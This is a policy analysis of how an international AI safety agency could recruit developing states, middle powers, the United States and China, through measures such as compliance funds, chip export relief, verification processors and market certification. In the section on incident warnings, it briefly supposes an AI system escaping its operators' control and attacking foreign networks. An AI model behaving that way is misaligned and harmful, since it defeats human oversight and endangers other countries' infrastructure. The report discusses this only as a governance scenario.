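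On 15 November 2026 the State Department announced that ten countries had signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. They are the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the UAE. According to VOA (2026), they will coordinate against economic coercion, supply disruptions, and the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. They also treat ports, energy and computer networks as critical infrastructure. None of these provisions concerns the testing of AI models.

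A state can belong to Pax Silica and still support an AI agency. Australia, Singapore and the UAE signed both the San Francisco Declaration and the Finnish–Norwegian call, and Germany, Kazakhstan and the Netherlands signed the call and belong to Pax Silica. But Pax Silica makes staying out of an agency more attractive to its members, because they can hope for reliable supplies and American goodwill without submitting to inspections. If Washington ever made them choose, an agency without the United States would have trouble matching those benefits.

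China's foreign ministry responded to the declaration by opposing "closed, exclusive groupings", in VOA's paraphrase. When it launched Pax Silica, the State Department had said that it did not want to isolate any country. So far the group has little money to hand out. After the group's June summit, the State Department invited applications for three agreements worth $1 million to $50 million each. They would fund a system for tracking shipments of chips and minerals, with a pilot in Panama. An AI agency might want similar records to see where large numbers of chips are going.

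### From Geneva to Geneva

The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It was a forum where all 193 UN members could discuss AI governance with companies, researchers and campaigners, but they did not negotiate a treaty. Tanner and colleagues summarise a later meeting, where some participants saw the Dialogue as the first real opportunity for poorer countries to influence global AI governance, while others found the discussion abstract.

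The consultations beforehand drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Many governments would therefore enter negotiations over a safety agency with capacity-building as their first priority.

The dialogue will meet again in New York in May 2027, the last session its present mandate covers. Switzerland will host the next AI summit in Geneva in June 2027, part of a separate series that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by the commentators Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr for middle powers to take a common safety agenda to that summit, including clear limits on frontier development. Governments have not yet adopted the proposal.

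The Group of 20 large economies will meet sooner, in Miami in December 2026. Trump and Xi will probably hold their fourth meeting of the year there, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Britain takes over the group's presidency in 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham intends to put AI at the top of its agenda. Because Trump opposes an AI agency, the United States is unlikely to sponsor one during its presidency, so Britain's presidency offers a better opportunity.

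### What states hold and what they fear

The table below sorts states by what they could contribute to an agency or withhold from it. Some fit more than one group. Most of the objections in the table are inferences from states' interests, because few governments have yet had to say whether they would accept an actual treaty.

| Group | What they hold | Outside option | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|---|
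| United States and China | Leading laboratories and most of the compute | Develop AI under their own rules | Inspections could expose secrets, and limits could favour the rival |
| Chip suppliers, such as the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan | Machines, chips, memory and materials | Keep selling under American-led arrangements | Lost sales and retaliation from a larger power |
| States with capital and energy, such as the UAE, Qatar and Saudi Arabia | Money, electricity and sites for data centres | Host foreign companies under private or bilateral deals | Limits on data centres before their investments pay off |
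| Other middle powers, such as Britain, France, Canada, India and Brazil | Markets, expertise and some AI companies | Buy foreign AI and benefit from any restraint by the leaders | Rules that bind their companies while the leaders stay out |
| Developing states with little compute | Votes and legitimacy | Use whatever models are available, without new obligations | Permanent limits in return for vague benefits |

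The UN's scientific panel estimates that the United States has roughly 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent. An agency that included every country except China would therefore cover about 85 per cent of that power. If only the United States stayed out, it would cover about 25 per cent, and if both did, about 10 per cent. These shares are a rough guide, since they leave out smaller machines and ignore how well each country uses its chips.

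By the same figures, if an entry-into-force rule like Kyoto's required members with half of this computing power, the United States could block the treaty alone but China could not. If the rule required 90 per cent, either country could block it and so hold out for better terms, as Russia did over Kyoto.

The United States and China have different objections because the United States is ahead in AI. The American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, says the best defence against dangerous Chinese models is for American laboratories to keep their lead. A government that believes this will see any limit on its own laboratories as a security risk, even if the limit applies equally to China. China has about a fifth as much AI computing power as the United States, so it could accept equal limits more easily than a freeze at present levels, which would make its disadvantage permanent.

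States that supply chips and chipmaking equipment have more power over an agency than their own AI industries would suggest. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of those chips. South Korea dominates the fast memory used with them, and Japan supplies many of the materials. If these states shared their sales records, an agency could learn where much of the world's compute was going even if one of the leading AI states stayed out. But they are unlikely to help an agency against Washington's wishes, because all four would risk losing customers, and Taiwan and South Korea also rely on the United States for their security.

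Taiwan raises a further difficulty because it is not a UN member and China would oppose its joining as a state. An AI agency could work with Taiwan without admitting it as a member, as the IAEA has long done in applying safeguards there. Taiwan's separate statement on Pax Silica is a similar arrangement.

The Gulf states want a larger place in the AI industry, and they attract foreign companies because they can build quickly. An agency could make them less attractive by restricting new data centres or by letting inspectors see what customers are doing. A state that stayed out could try to attract companies that want to avoid the agency's rules. Yet the UAE and Bahrain signed the Finnish–Norwegian call, perhaps to have a say in rules that would affect them anyway. Their ability to attract companies from outside the agency is also limited, because the most advanced chips come mostly from American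 companies and the US government decides who may buy them.

Other middle powers have the clearest incentive to free-ride. If the United States and China agreed to slow down or test their systems more carefully, Britain or Brazil would be safer without joining. If middle powers joined while those two countries stayed out, they would be regulating companies such as France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere, which are trying to catch up. Some also want to keep control over how they monitor models. At the Paris meeting, Japan's prime minister supported closer cooperation on assessing risks but stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring.

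Middle powers acting together could reduce what the leaders gain by staying out. LaForge and Orr propose that these states require safety tests and independent audits for access to their combined markets. This resembles the Montreal Protocol's trade bans, but a government could replace a refrigerator containing CFCs with another model, whereas one that shut out the best AI systems might harm its own companies more than the supplier.

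Developing states with little compute could give up almost nothing at first by joining, since they have almost no frontier systems to inspect. If the 10 per cent of large-scale computing power outside the United States and China were spread evenly over the other 191 UN members, each would have about 0.05 per cent, and most have much less. Their objections are therefore likely to be about unfairness and distrust, because they could be agreeing to limits on something they hope to build later, under rules written mostly by the states that now lead in AI.

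Many of them also lack officials who could take part on equal terms. The commentary in IPS Journal notes that only a few countries have an AI ministry and those ministries cannot investigate or punish companies. A government could join the agency and still have no domestic official with the authority to carry out the agency's decisions.

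## What could draw developing states into an AI agency

An AI agency could offer developing states chips, access to advanced models or copies of them, money, training or help with testing. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) groups such offers into resources for building AI, access to finished systems and a share of the profits. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, an Oxford paper (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2025), proposes combining redistribution and technology transfer with measures to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading.

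An offer is an inducement only if the state could not get the same thing without joining. Dennis and colleagues warn that benefit-sharing may be redundant, because people in more than 150 countries have already downloaded free models and the price of using the best models keeps falling. An agency would therefore gain little by offering ordinary chatbots.

### What there is to share

| What the giver shares | Cost to the giver | What the recipient needs to use it | Can the giver withdraw it? |
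|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | High, and the giver may want them itself | Steady electricity, cooling, engineers, data | Hardly, once delivered |
| Cloud computing time | High at scale, but adjustable | Internet access, developers, data | Yes |
| Hosted access to a model | A small cost for each use | Internet access, devices, some training | Yes |
| Model weights | Almost nothing to copy, perhaps some lost sales | Computing power and engineers | No |
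| Money | The full amount | A government able to spend it well | Only payments not yet made |
| Training | Teachers and places | Jobs that keep graduates at home | No |
| Help with evaluation | Specialist staff and computing time | A few officials who can act on the results | Yes |

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. With hosted access, the model stays on the supplier's computers and users send it requests.

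Price keeps many people from using hosted models. Dennis and colleagues calculated in January 2025 that a year of ChatGPT at $20 a month would take at least a fifth of the average annual income in low-income countries. A subsidy could solve that problem, but about a third of the world's people lack reliable internet access. In sub-Saharan Africa only 37 per cent were online in 2023, and one study there put the figure at 12 per cent in rural areas.

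The resources also depend on each other. A data centre is of little use without engineers, and engineers who can't get computing time at home tend to leave. Reportedly, only one in five AI researchers trained in India stayed there in 2022. If an agency paid to train 100 specialists and 80 emigrated, it would have paid for five training places for each specialist who stayed.

Money is the most flexible offer because a government can spend it on power lines or internet cables first. But it is hard to get from donors. In 2023, only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN's foreign aid target of 0.7 per cent of national income. A promised share of AI companies' future profits would be even less certain, for the same reasons that royalties on undiscovered drugs are uncertain.

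Help with AI evaluation looks like the best-value incentive an agency could offer. It is cheap, needs little local infrastructure, and trains officials in work the agency needs them to do anyway. But it won't create many jobs or build a clinic, so few governments would join for that help alone.

### Chips for Peace

Cullen O'Keefe, an American lawyer who works on AI policy, proposed a bargain of this kind in *Chips for Peace* (2024). The name recalls Atoms for Peace. A coalition of states, probably led by the United States, would make three commitments:

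1. Each member regulates frontier AI development in its own territory to protect public safety.
2. Members share the benefits of AI, especially with states that would otherwise miss out, to make up for the burden of regulation.
3. Members work together to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading and to keep outsiders from undercutting their rules. Their control of the chip supply gives them leverage.

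A recipient would promise to adopt safety rules and not to develop or pass on high-risk capabilities. For a country without a frontier laboratory, this promise would mostly cover its future conduct and any data centres it hosts for foreign companies.

O'Keefe's proposal is a framework rather than a draft treaty, and it leaves open much of how compliance would be checked. National regulators would presumably supervise companies, and members would have to check that the regulators did their job. Dennis and colleagues suggest that cloud providers could classify what customers are doing to detect anyone training a high-risk model, though this requires the providers' cooperation. They also describe building controls into future chips, which would not affect chips already in use.

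The first commitment is the plan's immediate problem, because the American government currently rules out mandatory licensing of its own developers. A coalition it led could hardly ask Kenya or Brazil to regulate theirs more strictly. The third commitment also resembles the nuclear suppliers' export rules, which many developing states resent.

### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Studies of nuclear assistance support treating fuel technology differently from harmless help such as radiotherapy. This distinction is harder to make for AI because the same general-purpose model that helps a hospital write software can also help a criminal attack a hospital.

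Model weights are the closest match to the research reactor Canada gave India. Once a state has a copy, nobody can take it back, and an engineer can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Anyone with a copy can also pass it on at almost no cost, which isn't true of a reactor. Enough chips also add to a state's dangerous capability, but inspectors can count them, and they lose much of their value as faster ones come out.

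Hosted access is easier to limit because the supplier can refuse dangerous requests, offer an older or more specialised model, and cut off a user who breaks the terms. But users sometimes get around safeguards, and developers can train a new model on a hosted model's answers. Evaluation services probably add least to dangerous capability, as long as the agency doesn't circulate detailed instructions for defeating safeguards.

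The features that make hosted access safer for the giver also make it less reliable for the recipient. A health ministry that builds its services around a hosted model could lose them overnight in a diplomatic quarrel. An agency could reduce this fear by writing the grounds for suspension into its contracts. It might allow immediate suspension in a safety emergency but otherwise require several months' notice and the approval of a majority of donors and a majority of recipients. States could also run basic services on older models whose weights are already public, since sharing those again would add almost no danger.

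### The offers already on the table

China has an early lead in recruiting developing states. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). RIA Novosti's *Россия и КНР создали организацию по сотрудничеству в области ИИ* (2026) lists twelve Asian countries, ten African ones, Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela, Russia, Belarus and Serbia. No member of the G7 or the European Union signed, as The Business Times' *Waico* reports. Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Qianlong's *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026).

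Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that China's legislature ratified the WAICO agreement on 6 November. Three days later the foreign ministry said that China was the first to ratify and that WAICO had 38 founding members, according to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026). Russia's government accepted the agreement later that month, according to Vesti's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*. It is unclear whether the organisation legally exists yet. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* gives 26 November as both the date the agreement takes effect and the date of the Russian resolution accepting it.

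WAICO appears to require little of its members. Interfax's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в сфере ИИ* (2026) lists its main functions as aligning technical standards, helping systems work together and encouraging open-source development. None of these involves inspecting laboratories or testing frontier models. Kazakhstan's government wanted to share good practice, build its capacity and narrow the technology gap, according to Zakon.kz's *Казахстан стал учредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества по искусственному интеллекту*. Russia also hoped to promote its AI products abroad.

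The most specific offer so far is 5,000 specialised training places for developing countries, described by Tsinghua CISS, a research centre in Beijing. Split evenly, that would be about 135 places for each of WAICO's 37 members other than China. If non-members can also get places, the offer is aid rather than a reason to join. Xinhua's reports on the launch and the ratification give no figure for WAICO's funding.

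The American offer is more commercial. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the creation of the American AI Exports Program, under which groups of companies assemble packages of chips, data centres, models, security and applications to sell abroad. The government can help selected packages with loans, guarantees and diplomatic support, and all of them must comply with American export controls. Recipients become customers of American suppliers without joining an organisation or taking on general safety duties. Earlier public finance for such sales was very small. Dennis and colleagues report that the US Export-Import Bank authorised nearly $8 million for purchases of American AI between January 2020 and September 2023.

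The UN offer is the least restrictive and the least certain. In the Global Digital Compact of 2024, governments asked the secretary-general to propose voluntary ways to fund AI capacity-building. In February 2026 António Guterres called for a Global Fund on AI with a target of $3 billion for skills, data and affordable computing power. The target does not commit anyone to contribute, and the fund could stay nearly empty, as the Cali Fund for biodiversity has.

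### How rival offers change the price

Competition raises an agency's price only under certain conditions. Suppose that joining would cost a state 6 and bring it help worth 7. It would join for a net gain of 1. Now a rival body offers help worth 4 and asks for nothing in return:

| Situation (invented figures) | Value of staying out | Value of joining | Extra payment needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rival offer | 0 | 1 | 0 |
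| The rival helps only states outside the agency | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| The state can take both, and they offer different things | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| The state can take both, but the offers overlap, so the agency's help adds only 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

So far states have not had to choose. Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa signed both the WAICO agreement and the Finnish–Norwegian call for oversight of frontier models, and Kazakhstan also belongs to the American-led Pax Silica. The last row is therefore the most realistic for now, since all the offers include some training or capacity-building. If Washington made export finance conditional on staying out of an agency, the second row would apply.

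An agency that needs to offer a state an extra 2 can pay it, or can cut the state's compliance costs from 6 to 4 by asking for fewer reports and inspections. Asking for less is tempting because it needs no donor, and competition between nuclear suppliers seems to have weakened their conditions in the same way. Lighter inspections do little harm at first in a state with almost no computing power, but they become dangerous if a foreign company later builds a large data centre there to avoid stricter rules elsewhere.

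The agency would be safer offering things its competitors don't, such as independent tests of the models a country is about to buy, early warning of serious incidents and a vote on standards. A government choosing between American and Chinese systems has good reason to want the models tested by a body that sells neither.

Competition does have an advantage for developing states. TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that Beijing presents its low-cost, open-source models as a way to narrow global inequality. Whatever China's motives, a country that can use those models depends less on the terms an American supplier or an agency proposes.

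### A fund that pays the cost of joining

An agency could pay each developing member's incremental costs of compliance, as the Montreal Protocol does. A small state with no frontier developer and a few ordinary data centres would need a law, a register of large computing sites, a regulator, yearly reports and staff to receive inspectors.

All figures below are illustrative assumptions. The regulator has twelve staff, each costing $40,000 a year, and the state would have hired four of them without the treaty. Reports cost $80,000 a year and inspections $60,000. Both start in the fourth year, after a three-year grace period. The agency pays its own inspectors. Prices stay constant for ten years.

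| Item | Total cost over ten years | What the fund pays |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting the law and setting up the register | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Reporting software | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Regulator's staff | $4,800,000 | $3,200,000 |
| Yearly reports | $560,000 | $560,000 |
| Receiving inspectors | $420,000 | $420,000 |
| **Total** | **$6,480,000** | **$4,880,000** |

For 100 such states, the fund would need $488 million over ten years, or about $49 million a year. That is roughly 15 per cent of what donors provided each year to the Multilateral Fund for 2024 to 2026. If staff cost twice as much and the states would have hired none of them without the treaty, the fund would need about $113 million a year, still about a third of the Multilateral Fund's annual budget.

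The three-year grace period saves only $420,000 per state. Its main value is giving the regulator time to recruit and train staff before it has to report. The grace period should not apply to very large data centres, which should have to report and admit inspectors from the first day. Otherwise companies could use the three years to build them in places where inspectors were not yet allowed.

Paying only the incremental cost leaves a state no better off, so the fund must also give it a reason to join. The fund could add $500,000 a year for each state in credits for hosted models and computing time. Dennis and colleagues priced moderate use of an advanced model at about $18 a month in early 2025. At that rate, the credits would cover roughly 2,300 teachers, health workers or researchers in each state. With these credits included, the whole fund would cost about $99 million a year for 100 states.

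The credits should stop, after notice, if a state leaves or persistently refuses inspection. The set-up money could be paid at ratification and the rest in yearly instalments after each report is submitted. If donors fall behind on payments, the state's duties should be suspended in proportion to the shortfall. This would protect the state more strongly than the 1990 ozone amendments do.

Paying countries of similar size the same amount would avoid arguments over which officials a government would have hired anyway. States would also gain little by holding out, since those that joined late would get the same rate.

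The figures are small enough that the total is unlikely to be the main obstacle, but finding donors is harder. If donors used the Multilateral Fund's original scale, on which the United States owed 25 per cent, and the United States stayed out, every other donor would have to pay a third more to raise the same total. Donors might also question the value of paying, since most recipients have little computing power to inspect. The best answer is that the fund wins broad support for common rules and makes it harder for companies to find a country without rules.

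### Dependence, charity and influence

Some developing states want to build their own AI, but hosted models and donated credits could leave them permanently reliant on foreign suppliers. Clare, Manning and Dennis note in their summary of *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* that leading AI states could use such dependence to influence recipients, and might consider that an advantage. Buying from several suppliers, training local engineers and keeping public models for basic services would reduce the danger. These measures cannot remove it, because an agency that does not own the models or the chips cannot force a company or its government to keep supplying them.

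Another objection is that the fund offers charity instead of a vote. When WAICO was launched, Guterres said that "Every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). WAICO offers its members a place from the start, though SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* reports that it was still settling its leadership and governance after the signing. An AI agency would compare badly with WAICO if it invited developing states in only after the leading powers had written the rules.

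Equal seats on the fund's board would meet part of this objection. But controlling $99 million a year matters much less than deciding which AI systems are too dangerous to build, and the leading states are unlikely to let a majority of small states decide that. A compromise would give developing members an equal say over the fund and require their consent before the agency adds to their obligations. They would still have little say over limits on the leading laboratories.

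Critics could fairly call that money without influence. But these states have almost no influence over the leading laboratories now, and membership could at least give them test results, incident reports and trained officials. With these, a government could refuse an unsafe system for its hospitals or power grid, and several governments refusing together might persuade a supplier to fix it. This argument is much weaker if the United States and China stay out, because the agency might then have no access to the most advanced models before release.

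## What could draw AI-capable rival states into an AI agency

A fund could cover a small state's costs of joining an AI agency, but no plausible fund would matter much to the United States or China. The record three-year budget of the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund is $965 million. If donors had given that much every three years since 1991, the fund would have received about $11.6 billion by the end of 2026, well above the real total. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026 alone, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). Not all of that is for AI, but at that rate the four companies would spend $11.6 billion in about six days.

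It is also hard to see who would pay. The two states with the most to give up are the world's two largest economies, so each would mostly be paying the other. Their main worry is that one of them might slow down while the other carried on in secret, and money would not address that. An American president who suspected China of doing this would want inspectors.

### When the leading state would join

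Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, offer a simple model of this choice. (The guarantees in the title would come from a proposed security processor on each AI chip, which could prove how the chip had been used or block forbidden uses.) Two rival powers either keep an agreement on AI or race each other. The model has four quantities:

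- **The shared outcome** is what each side gets if both cooperate, avoid disaster and keep roughly the present balance of power. Its value is set at 1.
- **The value of winning**, W, is what a decisive technological lead would be worth compared with the shared outcome.
- **The risk of catastrophe**, p, is the chance that a race ends in disaster for both sides, which is worth 0.
- **The chance of winning**, q, is a state's chance of coming out ahead if there is no catastrophe. Losing is also worth 0.

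A state can expect W × (1 − p) × q from racing, and it will join if that is less than 1. Aarne and Petrie suggest that W is at most 1.5 and p at least 10 per cent. They claim that a state with an 80 per cent chance of winning might still join, but this depends on the exact values:

| Value of winning | Risk of catastrophe | Leader expects from racing | Weaker state expects from racing | Does the leader join? |
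|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 20% | 0.96 | 0.24 | Yes |
| 1.5 | 10% | 1.08 | 0.27 | Only with a concession worth more than 0.08 |
| 3 | 10% | 2.16 | 0.54 | No, because it needs 1.16 more and the weaker state can spare only 0.46 |

When the risk is 10 per cent and winning is worth 1.5, the weaker state can easily make the concession. An equal agreement gives it 1 instead of 0.27, so it could give up almost 0.73 and still gain. It might accept more inspections than the leader or let the leader keep more computing power. But Aarne and Petrie put the value of winning between 2 and 10 if governments value extra territory and resources in proportion to their size. At those values, a deal may be impossible whatever concessions are offered.

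As Aarne and Petrie acknowledge, the model probably makes joining look too attractive, because it treats losing to a rival as no better than extinction. If losing were worth 0.3, the leader facing a 20 per cent risk could expect 1.008 from racing and would no longer join an equal agreement.

Nobody can measure these quantities, so each government's decision depends on what it believes they are. Raising the leader's estimate of the risk from 10 to 20 per cent would do more to draw it into the agency than the concession of 0.08. Good evidence about the danger may persuade it more than anything a rival could offer. The evidence so far leaves plenty of room for disagreement. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, which Aarne and Petrie cite, the median respondent saw at least a 5 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction.

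### Limits that each side can check

Reciprocal limits directly address the fear of being overtaken, and only the rivals can offer them. They need verification because a member could still cheat. With a 10 per cent risk and winning valued at 1.5, cheating benefits a member only if it gives that member more than a 74 per cent chance of winning. If the other side finds out quickly, the chance may stay close to 50 per cent, but a long secret head start could push it much higher.

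*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) recommends a treaty that is the mildest of the recent proposals. Any developer using more than a set amount of computation to train a model would have to accept audits of the model, its security and its management. Government AI safety institutes could have development paused if they found an unacceptable risk. Otherwise development could continue, so a leading state would not have to give up its lead in advance.

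The difficulty is that each side would have to trust the other's auditors. The most sensitive tests need access to a model's inner workings, and institutes may be able to run them only on models from their own country. The United States and China would then each have to rely on the other's institute for the results. Scholefield and colleagues also quote the British institute's warning that current tests cannot certify a system as safe.

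Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want much stricter limits. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, and define superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out humanity's destruction. Their draft has these main terms:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ computing operations. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had already used about four times that amount.
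- Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need approval and monitoring.
- Anyone with computing power above that of 16 H100s, an Nvidia chip, must keep it in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.
- Members ban research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify.

Scher and colleagues include the research ban because better methods reduce the computation needed for a given result by about a factor of three each year. If that continued for three years, a run at the computation limit could achieve what once took 27 times as much. They admit that their agreement would give up the American lead and could expose sensitive information, and they say the political will for it does not yet exist.

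The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends, but does not predict, a scenario called Plan A. The United States and China reach a deal in 2029, all AI research becomes public, and superintelligence is delayed until 2040. Dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. The scenario relies partly on "mutually assured compute destruction", which presumably means that each side could destroy the other's data centres if the deal collapsed. Open research would make progress harder to hide, but it would also require the leading state to give up much of the advantage that made it reluctant to join.

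Security processors could reduce the need for inspectors in laboratories, but each side would suspect the other of building in a hidden weakness. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc could make its own processor to the same specification and that the device could lock if the two gave different results. In their example, this might raise the added cost from 5 to 10 per cent of the chip's price. Processors that block forbidden uses also create a new risk that one state could find a way around them and race ahead while its rival's chips stayed locked.

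### Incident warnings and the talks between Trump and Xi

According to The News International's *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (2026), Trump and Xi agreed on a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue at their September 2026 summit in Washington, where they also extended their tariff truce and China promised to buy American coal. The article does not show that either side made AI talks a condition of the trade terms, so this was not necessarily issue linkage.

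Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In its account, China promised more cooperation on AI and a plan for "strategic stability", according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, but neither side announced a breakthrough. A day later Trump told reporters that "we're going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply.

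This is still a change for Trump, who had long argued that regulation would help China win. But the phrase "the two of us" fits his preference for bilateral promises.

Incident warnings are the easiest inducement to offer because neither side would have to slow its research. If an AI system escaped its operators' control and attacked foreign networks, an early warning could stop the victim from mistaking the accident for a deliberate attack. But a government may hide an incident that would embarrass it or reveal a secret capability, and its rival may not believe its explanation.

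Warnings are also a weak reason to join an agency, because the United States and China can exchange them directly. An agency would have to offer something more, such as reports from other countries or technical staff whom both states trust to investigate.

### Chips as a bargaining offer

The United States can offer China relief from its export controls on advanced AI chips. It has already relaxed them several times, mostly for commercial reasons. Fortune (2025) reported in August that Trump seemed to be treating the controls as tools for economic dealmaking. On 8 December 2025 he announced that American companies could sell high-end chips to China if the US government received 25 per cent of the revenue, according to FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025), a critical brief from a Washington think tank.

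A rule issued in January 2026 limited Chinese purchases of each type of chip to half the number already bought for use in the United States. CNAS (2026), another Washington think tank, estimated that this would allow China to buy up to 850,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips, which remain the most advanced it can buy under licence. China has ordered few of them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says China is trying to develop its own chips and is probably many years behind (Reuters, via AsiaOne).

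Days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened the controls again with a rule on remote access, which means renting computing power from chips in someone else's data centre. BIS (2026) said the rule would stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the existing controls. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that will give a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. That equals about 758 H100 chips, at 15,824 units each.

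The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. It was due to take effect on 19 November, the day of the Shenzhen meeting. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

Washington could still use the rule in a bargain with China. Officials will consider licence applications case by case, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), so they could approve more as China accepted safety commitments.

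Supporters of selling chips reasonably argue that the offer will lose value if Washington waits. Trump says that if American companies do not sell chips to China, "they'll make them themselves". Fortune reported in 2025 that China had developed satisfactory processors and powerful AI models despite the controls. If China will soon make what it needs, the United States should trade access to chips for something useful while China still wants them.

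Critics reply that computing power is the one area where the United States has a clear advantage, as the Atlantic Council's *Why exporting advanced chips to China endangers US AI leadership* argues. China generated more than twice as much electricity as the United States in 2024, so it could probably power many more chips if it had them. The United States also cannot take chips back once they have arrived, so delivering them in batches would let it withhold only those not yet sent.

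In the entry model, suppose that a large chip sale raised China's chance of winning from 20 to 35 per cent, with a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe and a value of winning of 1.5. The United States' expected payoff from a race would fall from 1.08 to 0.88. It would then prefer an equal agreement, but only because it had given up part of its lead. If China took the chips and then left the agreement, the United States would be worse off than before the sale. Ukraine faced the same problem when it handed over its warheads in return for assurances.

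Chips would also go to the weaker state, which needs less persuading in the model because it already gains far more than the leader from an equal agreement. Chips make more sense as a side payment if the proposed agreement is unequal. China would probably object to a freeze at present levels, for example, and extra computing power would partly answer that objection.

China, for its part, could offer the United States a dependable supply of critical minerals. It banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and other critical minerals to the United States, then suspended the ban, and the suspension was due to expire in late November. A dependable supply could be part of the side payment that a weaker state may have to make in the model. But either side could cut off the other later, so the exchange would need long-term contracts or large stockpiles.

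On balance, the critics are right to oppose selling the best chips before an agreement. Under the December 2025 offer, the United States would have taken a share of the revenue and, as FDD describes it, required no safety commitments. The weak demand for H200s also suggests that offering older chips would win little restraint from China. Rented computing power would be a safer offer because the supplier can monitor its use and end access if China breaks its promises, though China would keep any model it had already trained. If both sides eventually trusted a security processor, the United States could sell better chips that contained it.

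Disagreements within the American government could also undermine any promise of relief. The Commerce Department issued the remote-access rule, but the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets this as a sign of a split within the government. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has favoured selling chips to China, while Bessent takes a harder line. Congress could intervene too. According to Fudan University, a House committee has advanced a bill to bring allies' controls on chipmaking equipment into line with American ones. Democrats have signalled that they will press for strict chip controls when the new Congress meets in January. China would have good reason to discount a promise that a president or Congress could soon reverse, as Trump reversed the sanctions relief for Iran.

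### Markets closed to uncertified states

Other countries could offer access to their markets. Scholefield and colleagues describe a 2023 proposal by Trager and others for an international organisation that would certify whether each state enforced agreed AI standards. To be certified, a state would also have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. This resembles the Montreal Protocol's ban on trade with non-members. LaForge and Orr's plan would start on a smaller scale, by making access to middle powers' markets conditional on safety.

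Losing these markets would make staying out less attractive. In the model, if exclusion lowered the leader's expected payoff from racing by 0.1, from 1.08 to 0.98, the leader would join without a concession. But if winning were worth 3, its expected payoff from racing would still be 2.06, and it would stay out. Market access can therefore persuade a nearly undecided government, but not one that expects AI to give it lasting dominance.

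The threat is also hard to carry out. A country that shut out American models would hurt its own companies and might face American tariffs in return. China has a large home market and could sell to other uncertified states. Middle powers would have more success with narrower rules, such as requiring test results for AI used in hospitals, banks and power grids, where they could more easily do without an untested product.

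Other countries have less to offer the United States as sites for data centres than they might think. Trump said after the Shenzhen meeting that he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. If he enforces this, permission to build in another country will be worth little to Washington.

Scholefield and colleagues expect certification to be a powerful incentive if the leading AI states adopt it first. That seems right, but the incentive would help recruit other states, and how to recruit the leaders remains an open question. Likewise, under the superintelligence draft, the United States and China would start the coalition, and its members would then deny AI chips to outsiders.

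### Joint research, votes and a way out

Joint safety research appeals to both rivals because neither wants to lose control of its own systems. Several proposals include an international laboratory, and Scholefield and colleagues say shared money and talent could attract members. However, research that makes a model more reliable can also make it more capable, and the leading state would probably contribute more than it learned. If the results were published, states could use them without joining.

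Work on verification avoids much of this problem. Neither side would trust a security processor that the other had designed alone, so each needs the other's engineers. Aarne and Petrie point out that hidden weaknesses become harder to insert if the designers have to justify every choice to a suspicious partner. The project would also be useful before the states agreed on any limits.

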